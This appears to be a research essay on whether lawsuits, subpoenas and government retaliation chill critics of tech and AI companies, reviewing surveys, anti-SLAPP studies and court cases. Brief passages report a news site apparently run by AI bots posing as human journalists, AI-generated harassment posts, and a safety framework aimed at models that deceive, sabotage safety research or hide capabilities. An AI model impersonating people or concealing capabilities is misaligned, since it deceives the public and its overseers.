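In the first situation the survey's estimate is 27 percentage points too high, and in the second it is 13 points too low. A random sample of 90 people would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Sending the survey to ten times as many people would shrink that margin but not the errors in the table.

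Dissent Doe and Whittaker expected their survey to attract people who had received threats, and were somewhat surprised that 23 percent of respondents had never received one. The sample could still be badly skewed, for example if 60 percent of all security researchers have never received a threat.

Nonresponse could bias a survey of AI safety critics in either direction. Someone who is angry about a subpoena has a good reason to answer, and so does an advocacy group that wants the problem to look serious. But someone who signed a non-disparagement agreement might worry that answering would break it, and a lawyer would probably tell a client in the middle of a dispute not to respond. A researcher could get some idea of the direction by starting from a complete list of organisations and telephoning those that didn't reply.

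### The abandoned studies of X

In September 2023 the coalition ran an earlier survey at the request of the news agency Reuters. It emailed its members, of whom there were then just over 300, and several academic mailing lists, and 167 researchers from universities and civil society groups replied. They were studying X, formerly Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the year before. The Reuters reporter Sheila Dang published the results:

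- Researchers had cancelled 30 projects.
- Another 47 had stalled.
- Researchers had moved 27 to a different platform.
- A further 47 were still going, though some of those researchers expected trouble collecting new data.

The first three figures add up to 104 disrupted projects. By coincidence, 104 of the 167 respondents also said they were worried about legal action over their findings or their use of data. X had sued a nonprofit critic, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, that July. But one total counts projects and the other counts respondents, so the match doesn't show that fear of being sued by X had ended a hundred studies. Samuel came close to that claim two years later when he wrote that researchers had cancelled, suspended or altered over 100 studies "with most citing fear of being sued."

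Most respondents did report that fear, but the main reason they gave for stopping was a set of changes to X's API, the tool that outside software uses to collect posts. A majority told the coalition that they had cancelled or paused their work because of these changes. Academics could previously collect about 10 million posts a month for free. In February 2023 the company told them free access would end, and it later charged between $100 and $42,000 a month. According to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), a Columbia Journalism Review interview with Josephine Lukito, who helped run the survey, $100 bought 10,000 posts. Nearly every researcher who spoke to Dang said they couldn't afford the new prices. The company announced the change five months before it sued anyone over this kind of research, so many of these projects would have been at risk even without the lawsuit.

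Reuters itself got this right. Its opening sentence, which The Japan Times also carried, attributes the lost studies to limits on access.

The lawsuit may still have deterred some researchers. One researcher studying how people on X talk about rape moved the project to another platform, worried both about legal risk and about whether data collected without the API would be scientifically valid. Lukito thought Musk's readiness to sue had made researchers less willing to criticise X openly. But she put the share who were worried about legal action at "about 50 percent, perhaps a little bit more," compared with Dang's 62 percent. Neither figure measures how many researchers cancelled studies because of that worry.

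The 27 projects that moved clearly illustrate displacement. Reddit was the most popular new subject, followed by TikTok and YouTube, partly because those companies still offered researchers some data. The researchers kept working, but no one can learn about hate speech on X from a study of hate speech on Reddit. A former employee told Dang that X had ended free access because it urgently needed to cut costs and raise revenue. If that is true, the decision removed a good deal of scrutiny of X even though the company was not trying to frighten anyone.

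### Wikipedia readers after the surveillance disclosures

All of these surveys rely on people's own accounts of why they acted as they did. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) looked at behaviour instead. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), which showed that the agency was monitoring internet traffic on a huge scale. Penney examined whether people then became less willing to read about subjects that might make them look suspicious.

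He took terrorism-related subjects from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, and collected the number of views of the matching English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. His method was an interrupted time series. In its usual form, it fits one line to the months before an event and another to the months after:

views = α + βt + γA + δA(t − t₀)

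Here *t* is the month, *t₀* is the month of the event, and *A* is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The trend before the event is β. A negative γ means views dropped suddenly, and a negative δ means the trend was lower after the event than before it. Penney found both a sudden drop and a change in the trend.

Keller, in *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, describes a fall of almost 30 percent in traffic across 48 topics. Citizen Lab, where Penney was a fellow, reports in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that traffic fell even further for topics that people in a separate survey had rated as especially sensitive. A general loss of interest in terrorism wouldn't obviously explain why traffic fell most for the topics people most wanted to keep private.

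Still, an interrupted time series can't rule out the effects of other events at about the same time. People read about terrorist groups when those groups are in the news, and wars produced outliers that Penney had to deal with. He compared his articles with other groups of articles, which helps rule out a change in Wikipedia's traffic as a whole. But the keyword list wasn't a random sample of sensitive subjects, and the data stop a little over a year after the disclosures, which is a short time to establish a lasting effect.

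Other studies found weaker effects. Penney cites one by Sören Preibusch, who examined Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity. Preibusch also saw an immediate change in June 2013, but it "faded quickly." An experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people conform. Both studies also had weaknesses, since Preibusch's data ended in January 2014 and participants in the experiment had partly chosen whether to risk exposure. Schauer wrote in 1978 that the behavioural assumptions of chilling effects theory were "most likely unprovable." Penney's study makes that look too pessimistic, but it didn't settle the question.

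The study is good evidence that people may stop doing something lawful even when nobody has threatened them personally. It is much weaker evidence about how many critics a company could silence, because a reader loses very little by skipping an encyclopedia article.

A study of financial analysts in Hong Kong measured speech itself and had a better comparison group. *The Echoes of Muted Political Speech in Financial Speech* (2025) compares local and foreign analysts who covered the same companies before and after China imposed a national security law on the city in June 2020. When a company had bad news, local analysts became more optimistic in their forecasts than foreign ones, used vaguer language, and took longer to respond to its results. The effect was stronger for companies owned by the central government. Because both groups covered the same companies, changes in how those companies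 performed can't easily explain the difference. The analysts kept publishing, so a count of their reports would not have revealed the self-censorship. They feared a government rather than a company, so the findings may not apply to critics of AI companies.

American academics have also reported avoiding certain subjects under much milder legal pressure. In Ithaka S+R's *Monitoring State and Federal Policy Impacts on Research Practices*, 20 percent of researchers said they had avoided some topics because of state laws and policies, and the figure was 29 percent in states with laws against teaching "divisive concepts" or similar measures. These motives are also self-reported, but the gap between states suggests that the researchers weren't just expressing general gloom about politics.

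### What happens when critics become harder to sue

Anti-SLAPP laws let researchers study the same problem by looking at what happens when the threat of lawsuits weakens. If that threat was holding back criticism, criticism should increase after a law passes. These laws let courts dismiss a suit over speech early, usually pause demands for documents in the meantime, and often make the losing plaintiff pay the critic's lawyers. California passed the first in 1992. *When Speaking Freely Pays* (Guernsey, Serfling and Yan, 2026) reports that 40 states and the District of Columbia had one by 2026.

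Because the states passed their laws in different years, economists can compare the change in a state that passed a law with the change over the same period in states that had not. This difference-in-differences design removes the effects of nationwide events, such as a recession, and of permanent differences between states. Other events in the same state at about the same time can still distort the comparison.

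Most of the results suggest that critical speech increased after states passed anti-SLAPP laws. Chen, Li and Li (2025), in *Freedom of Expression and Stock Price Crash Risk*, found that media coverage became more negative. Guernsey and colleagues also found more negative news about companies, as well as worse ratings from employees on Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers. They also cite earlier evidence that SLAPPs became rarer and shorter.

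Lee, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Freedom of expression protection and corporate concealment of bad news*, found that companies issued more negative press releases after the laws passed. Some of the extra bad news in newspapers may therefore have come from the companies rather than from braver journalists. Lee and colleagues think companies disclosed more because executives could no longer count on keeping short sellers, employees and reporters quiet. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from what companies did.

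The most convincing evidence is about employees. *Freedom of Speech and Employee Disclosure* (2024) compares reviews of the same company at the same time, some protected by an anti-SLAPP law and some not, so a scandal at the company can't explain the difference. Protected reviews were more negative and more likely to mention fraud, discrimination or safety. They also matched the companies' actual safety and fraud violations much better, so the laws seem to have brought out real information as well as complaints.

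The effect on negative reviews was larger among people who were likely to know about the laws, such as attorneys. This supports Schauer's picture of a speaker who weighs legal risks, at least for people who know about them. Penney's objection that most people don't know the law may still hold for everyone else. Protected negative reviews were also less likely to disappear from the website, so part of the effect could come from the site taking down unprotected reviews rather than from employees being less frank without a law.

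No similar study seems to have counted what advocacy groups publish, but there is some indirect evidence. In *Silencing Pollution*, Chen, Ke and Kuang (2026) studied toxic emissions between 1990 and 2019 and found that companies polluted less after anti-SLAPP laws passed. The fall was greater where environmental groups were active, possibly because companies expected those groups to become harder to silence, or because the groups had won other changes at the same time.

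Schaufele (2022), in *Chilling Effects from Anti-SLAPP Laws*, found that the laws reduced construction in Canada. Cities had about 120 fewer single-family housing starts a month than expected without the laws, apparently because residents could now oppose a project without fearing a lawsuit from the developer. Schaufele also doubts that SLAPPs are as widespread as campaigners believe. Property developers were involved in only five of 52 anti-SLAPP motions in Ontario between 2016 and 2021, though courts dismissed the developers' claims in all five.

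American case counts need similar care. First Amendment Watch's *Introducing The SLAPP Back Initiative* identified 500 cases in which courts ruled on the merits of an anti-SLAPP motion in 2024, 69 of them involving the media. Judges fully or partly dismissed more than 200 claims that year, so many defendants who called a suit a SLAPP failed to persuade the judge. These counts also leave out critics who backed down after receiving a letter threatening a lawsuit.

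The studies share a technical problem because so many states eventually passed a law. Only 15 percent of the observations in Guernsey and colleagues' data come from states that never did. A conventional analysis would often compare later adopters with early adopters, which the law had already affected. Guernsey and colleagues calculated that about 41.5 percent of the conventional estimate would rest on such comparisons. They instead used companies in states without a law at the time to predict what would have happened to the other companies without one. They also had to assume that the law of a company's home state is the one that matters, although a company can sometimes sue elsewhere. They argue that errors from this assumption would hide a real effect more often than create a false one.

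### How far this applies to AI safety critics

Security researchers are probably the best match for the outside evaluators who test AI models. Both look for faults in a company's product, often without its permission, and may break its terms of service by doing so. But more than half of the respondents to the 2026 survey were employed as security researchers, and 73 percent of those who received legal threats consulted a lawyer. A small nonprofit may have no lawyer to consult. It may also be less willing to give way than a security company, for which a report may be little more than advertising. The survey's figure of 37 percent who had given way at some point could therefore be too low or too high for AI critics.

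The survey about X applies differently to evaluators, because an AI developer could end a lot of research by closing accounts or raising its prices, whatever its reasons. The Midas Project would hardly be affected, because it can track changes to companies' published safety policies by reading their websites.

Anti-SLAPP research is the best reason to expect that legal threats reduce criticism of AI companies, as they do for other companies. But it concerns lawsuits against speakers, and OpenAI didn't sue the nonprofits it subpoenaed. Researchers also can't repeat the before-and-after comparison for AI companies in California, because the state's anti-SLAPP law is older than all of them. AI insiders are also often easier to identify than Glassdoor reviewers. Thousands of people might have written an anonymous complaint about a warehouse, but perhaps only five know the result of a particular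 safety test, and their manager can guess which of them talked.

Any study of the 2025 subpoenas would be small, because only seven nonprofits are known to have received one. If two of them published less the next year, the cause might be a lost grant or parental leave. A better study would ask every group that campaigned on OpenAI's restructuring or on SB 53, with or without a subpoena, what publications it was planning before August 2025 and what became of them. To check the answers, a researcher would need much the same documents that groups refused to give OpenAI.

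## Court rulings on lawsuits and legal demands aimed at critics

Courts can get evidence that researchers can't. A judge can order people to hand over documents or answer questions under oath, where lying is a crime, and opposing lawyers can cross-examine witnesses. But a court decides only whether one speaker has met one legal standard, and American standards often don't require proof that anyone stopped speaking. The most relevant recent rulings also came without a trial, so they rest mainly on written statements and documents.

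### Membership lists and private strategy

In the 1950s Alabama's attorney general, John Patterson, tried to ban the NAACP, a civil rights group, from the state. He sued it for failing to register and demanded the names and addresses of all its members there. When the NAACP refused, a state court fined it $100,000 (over $1 million today). The Supreme Court overturned the fine in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and received threats, and the Court reasoned that forced disclosure would drive members away and stop others from joining. It found that Alabama had no interest strong enough to justify this.

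Associational privilege, a constitutional protection against forced disclosure of a group's members, donors or internal communications, originated in NAACP v. Alabama. Although the First Amendment restrains only the government, the privilege can still apply when a company demands documents in a lawsuit, because the company needs a judge to enforce its demand. The people who had punished NAACP members were largely private employers and neighbours, but the Court did not think this excused Alabama's demand for the group's membership lists.

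In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied the privilege to a private party's demand. Two couples were challenging Proposition 8, which had banned same-sex marriage in California, and they wanted the internal messages of the campaign that had promoted it. Campaigners swore that they would be less willing to take part in such discussions if they expected to have to disclose them. The court found this evidence short on particulars but accepted it, because it thought the danger self-evident. Its test has two stages:

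1. The group must show that disclosure would probably lead to harassment, a loss of members or trouble recruiting new ones, or would discourage its members in some other way that an outsider could recognise.
2. The side that wants the documents must then show that they are highly relevant to the lawsuit, which is a tougher standard than usual. It must also have tailored its request carefully, and be unable to get the information elsewhere.

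No court applied this test to OpenAI's subpoenas. The table shows how the argument would probably have gone for two of the broadest demands, which sought information about a watchdog group's funders and its contacts with lawmakers.

| Question | Every funder, with amounts and dates | All emails with lawmakers about a bill |
|---|---|---|
| Would disclosure deter people? | Probably, and donors could swear to it | Less clearly, since the emails have already left the group |
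| Are the documents highly relevant? | Only those about money from Musk or his associates | Only if Musk had a hand in the lobbying |
| Is the request carefully tailored? | No, because it covers donors with no link to Musk | No, because it covers every conversation about the bill |
| Is there another source? | Musk, who had to answer OpenAI's questions as a party | Musk, for any part he played |

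The group would have a strong case for protecting its donors. Its emails to a state senator's office would be harder to protect, because *Perry* covered private messages among the people planning a campaign, and a senator's aide is not one of them. A memo about which senators to approach would fit the ruling much better. The emails would probably still be safe from OpenAI, because most of them had nothing to do with Musk's lawsuit.

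OpenAI could have offered to let only its outside lawyers see the donor list. California made a similar promise in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), when it demanded the names of donors who had given certain charities more than $5,000 in a year. The state said it would keep the names confidential, but the Supreme Court held that the demand would deter donors anyway.

To claim the privilege, a group normally has to describe the documents it is withholding, and it may need to find donors who will sign statements about their fears. The rules also vary between courts. A federal court in Oklahoma, where the Midas Project's founder lives, would not be bound by *Perry*, although it would weigh similar factors.

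### When a fear is enough to sue

The privilege helps someone who is resisting a demand, but someone who sues must show "standing," meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists sued over an Army programme that collected information about civilian protest. They said the programme's existence deterred them, but they did not claim that the Army had taken any specific action against them. The Supreme Court held that such a "subjective" chill did not give them standing.

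*Laird* sensibly keeps courts from hearing every complaint about government policy. But it also leaves little legal recourse for onlookers, who may account for most of a chilling effect. If a state attorney general subpoenaed one AI watchdog group and another then quietly dropped a report, the second group would be a clear example of chilled speech, but it would have great difficulty suing.

A direct target of a legal demand is in a much better position. First Choice Women's Resource Centers is a religious nonprofit in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. In 2023 the state's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, subpoenaed 28 categories of its documents, including the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of most of its donors. No member of the public had complained about the group. Platkin said its website might have misled donors into thinking it provided abortions,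 and he wanted to ask some of them about this.

In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected two lower courts' holding that First Choice had suffered no injury because a state court had not yet ordered it to comply with a demand for donor information. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a demand for private donor information does harm from the moment an official makes it and for as long as it is outstanding. If a donor asked whether a gift could be kept private, the group could say only that it might or might not be. The case differed from *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) because Matthew Platkin, then New Jersey's attorney general, had singled out First Choice.

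The evidence of harm was weak by research standards. Several anonymous donors said they would have been less likely to give if they had known that a hostile official might see their names. The director said that recruiting donors would become harder, but nobody swore that a particular donor had left. The Court relied heavily on its earlier rulings that such demands "inevitably" deter people, and on what it called "commonsense inferences" about how donors behave. A court has good reason to presume harm here, because help would come too late if a group had to wait until its donors left. But the ruling does not establish that First Choice lost any money.

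King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) calls the decision a "new and potentially powerful tool" for people who receive government subpoenas. The U.S. Supreme Court decided only that First Choice could sue, and sent the case back to the appeals court without deciding whether the subpoena was lawful. First Choice sued under a statute that covers state officials, so Encode could not have used that statute against OpenAI. But if a company ever asked a judge to enforce a demand for Encode's donor list, Encode could quote Justice Gorsuch's reasoning about donors.

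### The articles that Media Matters did not publish

Much better evidence that a legal demand changed what critics published comes from Media Matters for America, a nonprofit that monitors conservative media. In November 2023 its reporter Eric Hananoki wrote that X was placing advertisements for companies such as Apple and IBM next to pro-Nazi posts. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit," and X sued Media Matters and Hananoki four days after the article appeared. The same day, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced he was investigating the group for fraud. He then demanded records of its spending, its funding for work on X, and its communications with advertisers.

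Media Matters sued Paxton for retaliation, and its staff described under oath what had changed:

- Hananoki said that his editors had turned down two of his articles, that he had held back ideas for related ones, and that he had left relevant details out of some that did appear.
- The editor in chief said that the group had changed how it reviewed articles, reduced its reporting, and not followed up the original story.
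- The chief operating officer said that staff were unwilling to discuss related subjects even among themselves, that other groups were working with Media Matters less, and that it had paused similar reporting on at least one other platform.

Judge Harry Edwards relied on these sworn statements in *Media Matters for America v. Paxton* (2025), in which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld an order blocking Paxton's demand. No critic of an AI company is known to have sworn to anything so specific. The staff had an interest in describing harm because they needed to show it to win. But someone could check the drafts and emails to verify a claim that editors had rejected two articles, which makes it harder to exaggerate than a vague complaint about fear.

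It is harder to say how much of this Paxton caused, because X sued on the same day over the same article, and that lawsuit alone would have made any sensible editor more careful. The court needed to find only that the harm was traceable to Paxton, so it had no reason to decide how much of it he caused. The court also examined his motive less closely than it might have, because he had never disputed in the lower court that the investigation was retaliatory. It did cite his press release, which called Media Matters a "radical anti-free speech organization." Edwards noted that Paxton had once signed a brief, in a case involving ExxonMobil, arguing that silencing a company with this kind of demand "harms everyone."

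Judge Karen Henderson agreed with the result but thought most of these injuries were self-inflicted. Paxton could not punish Media Matters for ignoring his demand unless a court first ordered it to comply, so in her view the group had chosen to censor itself over something that might never happen. She would have counted only the damage to its work with other groups. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in 2022 when Twitter (now X) sued Paxton over a demand he had sent it, though Twitter had also given few details about what it had stopped saying.

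Henderson's distinction makes some sense as a rule about who may sue, but it describes people's behavior poorly. A chilling effect is a choice made under pressure, so calling that choice voluntary would exclude most chilling effects by definition. *First Choice* has since weakened her position, at least for donor information, because the Supreme Court accepted that a reasonable group would cut back its advocacy before any court enforced the demand.

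Media Matters still faced other legal action after it won against Paxton. Missouri's attorney general had also opened an investigation, which a federal court blocked too, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded records that included the group's budgets and financial statements. Media Matters sued again, arguing that the commission was retaliating for the group's past reporting (D.C. Circuit, 2025). X meanwhile sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit let those cases go ahead because Media Matters had waited too long to object. It also reports that the group says it has spent millions of dollars on legal fights. A nonprofit with The Midas Project's budget would have run out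 of money long before the first favourable ruling.

### Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, a frontier developer, brought a retaliation case. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024 under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told the company to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in private emails, a public essay and an interview with the *New York Times*.

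On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to his terms, and the company publicly refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. More than a hundred worried business customers contacted Anthropic, which feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year. The company sued on March 9.

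Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27 in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). To prove retaliation, a plaintiff must show that the speech was protected, that the government's response would "chill a person of ordinary firmness," and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

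Officials' own statements made their motive unusually easy to judge. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance," and the memo justifying the designation cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Officials' actions also fitted badly with a fear that Anthropic might sabotage its own software. At the February meeting, Hegseth had threatened, as an alternative, to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude. Soon after blacklisting Anthropic, the department was still pursuing a contract with it and told the company, "we are very close here."

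The government answered that it was reacting to Anthropic's position in a contract negotiation, and would have seen the same risk if the company had refused without saying so publicly. This is a serious argument, because a customer may drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere. But the same restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the government praised Claude and granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance. The government also said it worried that Anthropic might secretly alter its model regardless of what the contract allowed. If that worry was the reason, Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the terms, and its refusal does not explain much of the government's action.

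The evidence that anyone fell silent was weaker. Trade associations told the court that government contractors feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work in AI warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about AI's risks. Neither group is quoted as identifying a statement that someone had withheld, and Amodei had kept speaking out. This did not hurt Anthropic's case, because the legal test is whether the government's actions would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and the government did not dispute that point. The ruling provides strong evidence that officials meant to punish criticism, but little evidence of how much criticism they prevented.

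Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) report in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* that Lin entered final judgment and cancelled the designation, but that another remained in place. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had made the remaining designation under a different statute, and that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling. Anthropic was challenging that designation in the D.C. Circuit. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026), three judges refused in April to suspend it but agreed that the case needed a speedy decision. The D.C. Circuit case was still open in early September.

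### X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

Critics can use retaliation claims of this kind against officials, but a critic sued by a company needs a different defence. Lawyers call such a suit a SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation) if it burdens speech about a public matter whether or not it succeeds.

X's 2023 case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is the best-known recent example involving a technology company. CCDH had reported that hate speech on X rose after Musk bought the company. According to The Nightly's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*, X accused the group of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers and of cherry-picking posts to support false claims. Nayar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, notes that X's legal claims included breach of contract and violation of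 a computer fraud law. X did not sue for defamation.

X's choice to sue CCDH for breach of contract rather than defamation matters for researchers who test AI models, since their work often breaks a developer's usage policy. In a defamation case, X would have had to prove that CCDH had published something false. A contract claim depends on whether CCDH broke X's terms of service by "scraping," or collecting posts automatically, and a researcher can break those terms even if everything they report is true.

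Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X Corp.'s lawsuit against CCDH on March 25, 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). He based this conclusion mainly on X's own complaint, which sought to recover advertising revenue lost because of CCDH's reports, so he did not need internal emails or testimony from Musk. The Knight Institute, which had supported CCDH, had argued that companies should not be able to use contract claims to collect damages for harm to their reputations (*Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*).

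X appealed. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information. At the start of October 2026, more than three years after X sued, CCDH was apparently still waiting for a ruling.

### How anti-SLAPP laws work, and where they fail

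Breyer used California's anti-SLAPP law to reject X's state-law claims. According to O'Melveny's *Ninth Circuit Reverses Course on Anti-SLAPP Appeals* (2025), a judge first considers whether the claim arises from protected conduct, such as speech on a public issue. If it does, the plaintiff must show a probability of winning. A plaintiff who fails to do so loses the claim and normally pays the defendant's attorney fees.

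California's anti-SLAPP law is much less reliable in federal court, where federal rules of procedure apply. In October 2025 the full Ninth Circuit decided in *Gopher Media v. Melone* that a defendant who loses an anti-SLAPP motion no longer has a right to appeal immediately. The critic may now have to pay for discovery and perhaps a trial before appealing. Six of the judges also disagreed about whether the law should apply in federal court. Haynes Boone's *Ninth Circuit Eliminates Right of Immediate Appeal* reports that two were in favour and four against, and lists five other federal circuits that refuse to apply such laws. For now, the California law still applies there under an older precedent, including its award of legal fees, according to Jenner & Block's *An Erie October Surprise*. Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Takes Sting Out of California Anti-SLAPP Law Again* includes the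 bleaker view that the fee award is "all that really remains" of the law in federal court.

Critics sued in federal court may lose the protection of California's anti-SLAPP law. In January 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Berk v. Choy* that federal courts can't apply a Delaware law requiring patients who sue for medical malpractice to file an expert's statement with their complaint. The Court reasoned that the federal rules already determine what a plaintiff must provide at that stage. California's anti-SLAPP law similarly makes plaintiffs show early that they have a case. Ehrlich (2026), in *How Berk v. Choy validates 25 years of Ninth Circuit dissents*, thinks the Court's reasoning applies equally to California's law, and Chance and Cuff (2026), in *Supreme Court Ruling Signals Trouble Ahead for Anti-SLAPP Statutes in Federal Court*, also expect difficulties. In May, Bloomberg Law's *California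 Anti-SLAPP Law Takes a Hit in Supreme Court Ruling* (2026) still treated the matter as an open question.

Anti-SLAPP motions generally don't cover third-party subpoenas. A defendant files an anti-SLAPP motion to ask a judge to strike a claim against them, and OpenAI had made no claim against Encode or the other nonprofits it subpoenaed. Federal rules also govern the subpoenas. The District of Columbia has a special motion to quash demands for a speaker's identity, but the D.C. Circuit is among the courts that won't apply the District's anti-SLAPP law in federal cases.

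The recipients would therefore have had to rely on associational privilege and the ordinary protection against undue burden, which might well have defeated the broadest demands. But a group that wins a motion to quash usually still pays its own lawyer, whereas CCDH could ask to recover its legal fees under the anti-SLAPP law.

Recent reforms do little about this. Ohio and Iowa adopted anti-SLAPP laws in 2025, but states can't set the procedure that federal courts use. Congress can, and in December 2024 Senator Ron Wyden and Representatives Jamie Raskin and Kevin Kiley introduced a bill for a national anti-SLAPP law. It expired weeks later when that Congress ended. A new version could settle whether anti-SLAPP protections apply in federal court, but it would help a watchdog group in Encode's position only if it covered subpoenas to third parties as well as lawsuits against critics.

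## What critics said and did after the pressure

There is no sign that any of the seven nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025 stopped criticising the company, though some changed what they criticised or how hard they pushed. The Midas Project might have seemed the easiest to frighten because it had a tiny budget and could not get legal insurance.

### The Midas Project

In February 2026, a month after SB 53 began requiring the largest developers to follow their published safety plans, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help someone do serious damage. The framework calls for extra safeguards on such models to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim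 it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards and so had broken the law.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company said the extra safeguards applied only to a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that it had found no such ability when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report released with the model.

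The Midas Project replied that OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, yet an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

The second answer seems better. SB 53 lets a developer choose its own safety plan and change it later, so the law achieves very little if the developer can also explain afterwards what the plan meant. Outsiders can only hold OpenAI to the text, though the company's reading may well be what its staff always intended. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars.

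The Midas Project was bold to publish this, whoever is right about the wording. A false claim that a company broke the law can be defamatory, and the group had no insurer to pay for a lawyer. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, could have chosen from plenty of milder subjects, so the subpoenas do not seem to have frightened him.

Johnston also moved to other subjects. In June 2025, two months before the subpoenas, his group and the Tech Oversight Project had published *The OpenAI Files*, which questioned OpenAI's leadership and commitment to safety (Fortune, 2025). In 2026 he wrote more about political influence, in a publication called Model Republic. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) pointed out suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, who all opposed a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China.

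That spring Nathan Calvin of Encode forwarded Johnston an interview request from a reporter named Michael Chen, who almost certainly did not exist. For *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston ran all 94 articles on Chen's supposed news site, The Wire by Acutus, through an AI-text detector, which flagged 69 percent as entirely AI-generated and another 28 percent as partly so. The code that the site sent to every visitor's browser contained a reference to an "AI interviewer."

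Johnston then tried to find out who was behind the site. One of the few people promoting its articles ran a public relations firm that listed the consultancy Targeted Victory as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive had co-founded Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's president helped to fund. This is suggestive, but a firm with several clients could have produced the site for any of them, or for none. In *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, Landymore called the links to OpenAI "circumstantial yet eyebrow-raising." OpenAI did not answer his questions before he published.

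OpenAI finished its restructuring in October 2025, so there was less reason to keep writing about it, and a super PAC with more than $100 million is hardly a safer target. The change of subject should therefore not be read as a retreat. The change in sources is more worrying. The 2026 work relied mostly on published safety documents, social media posts and website code, and less on former employees talking in confidence. Former employees may have become warier of the group, or Johnston may not have needed them for these stories.

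The pressure continued after the subpoenas. Johnston wrote that an anonymous Twitter account had begun attacking him with AI-generated posts, and he blamed the same political network. Acutus also targeted John Sherman, an AI safety advocate who had said on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood AI's risks. Sherman's remark deserved criticism, but the site also threatened his income. It named the clients of his unrelated video business and said it had asked each of them whether they would keep working with him.

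### Encode's restraint

Encode also kept campaigning. In February 2026 Calvin publicly took The Midas Project's side over GPT-5.3-Codex and wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me." Encode joined Public Citizen and others in a petition against a federal ban on state AI laws, and says more than 3,800 Massachusetts voters signed it. It also supported an Illinois law that goes further than SB 53. From January 2027 that law will require large developers to undergo outside audits and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines starting at $1 million.

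Yet the clearest sign that any recipient softened its response also comes from Encode. The subpoena brought the group more attention than it had ever had. According to the summary of her interview with Qureshi, Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, chose to use that attention with "strategic restraint," and the group would have to negotiate with OpenAI for years to come.

Whether this counts as a chilling effect is debatable, because it depends on why Revanur held back. It does if she feared what OpenAI might do next. If she thought a public feud would make it harder to pass bills, her restraint looks more like ordinary politics, in which lobbying groups soften their criticism to get a hearing, and she might have made the same choice if OpenAI had never subpoenaed anyone. The restraint also had limits, since Calvin had already accused OpenAI of intimidation in front of a huge audience, and four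 months later he accused it of ignoring its own safety plan.

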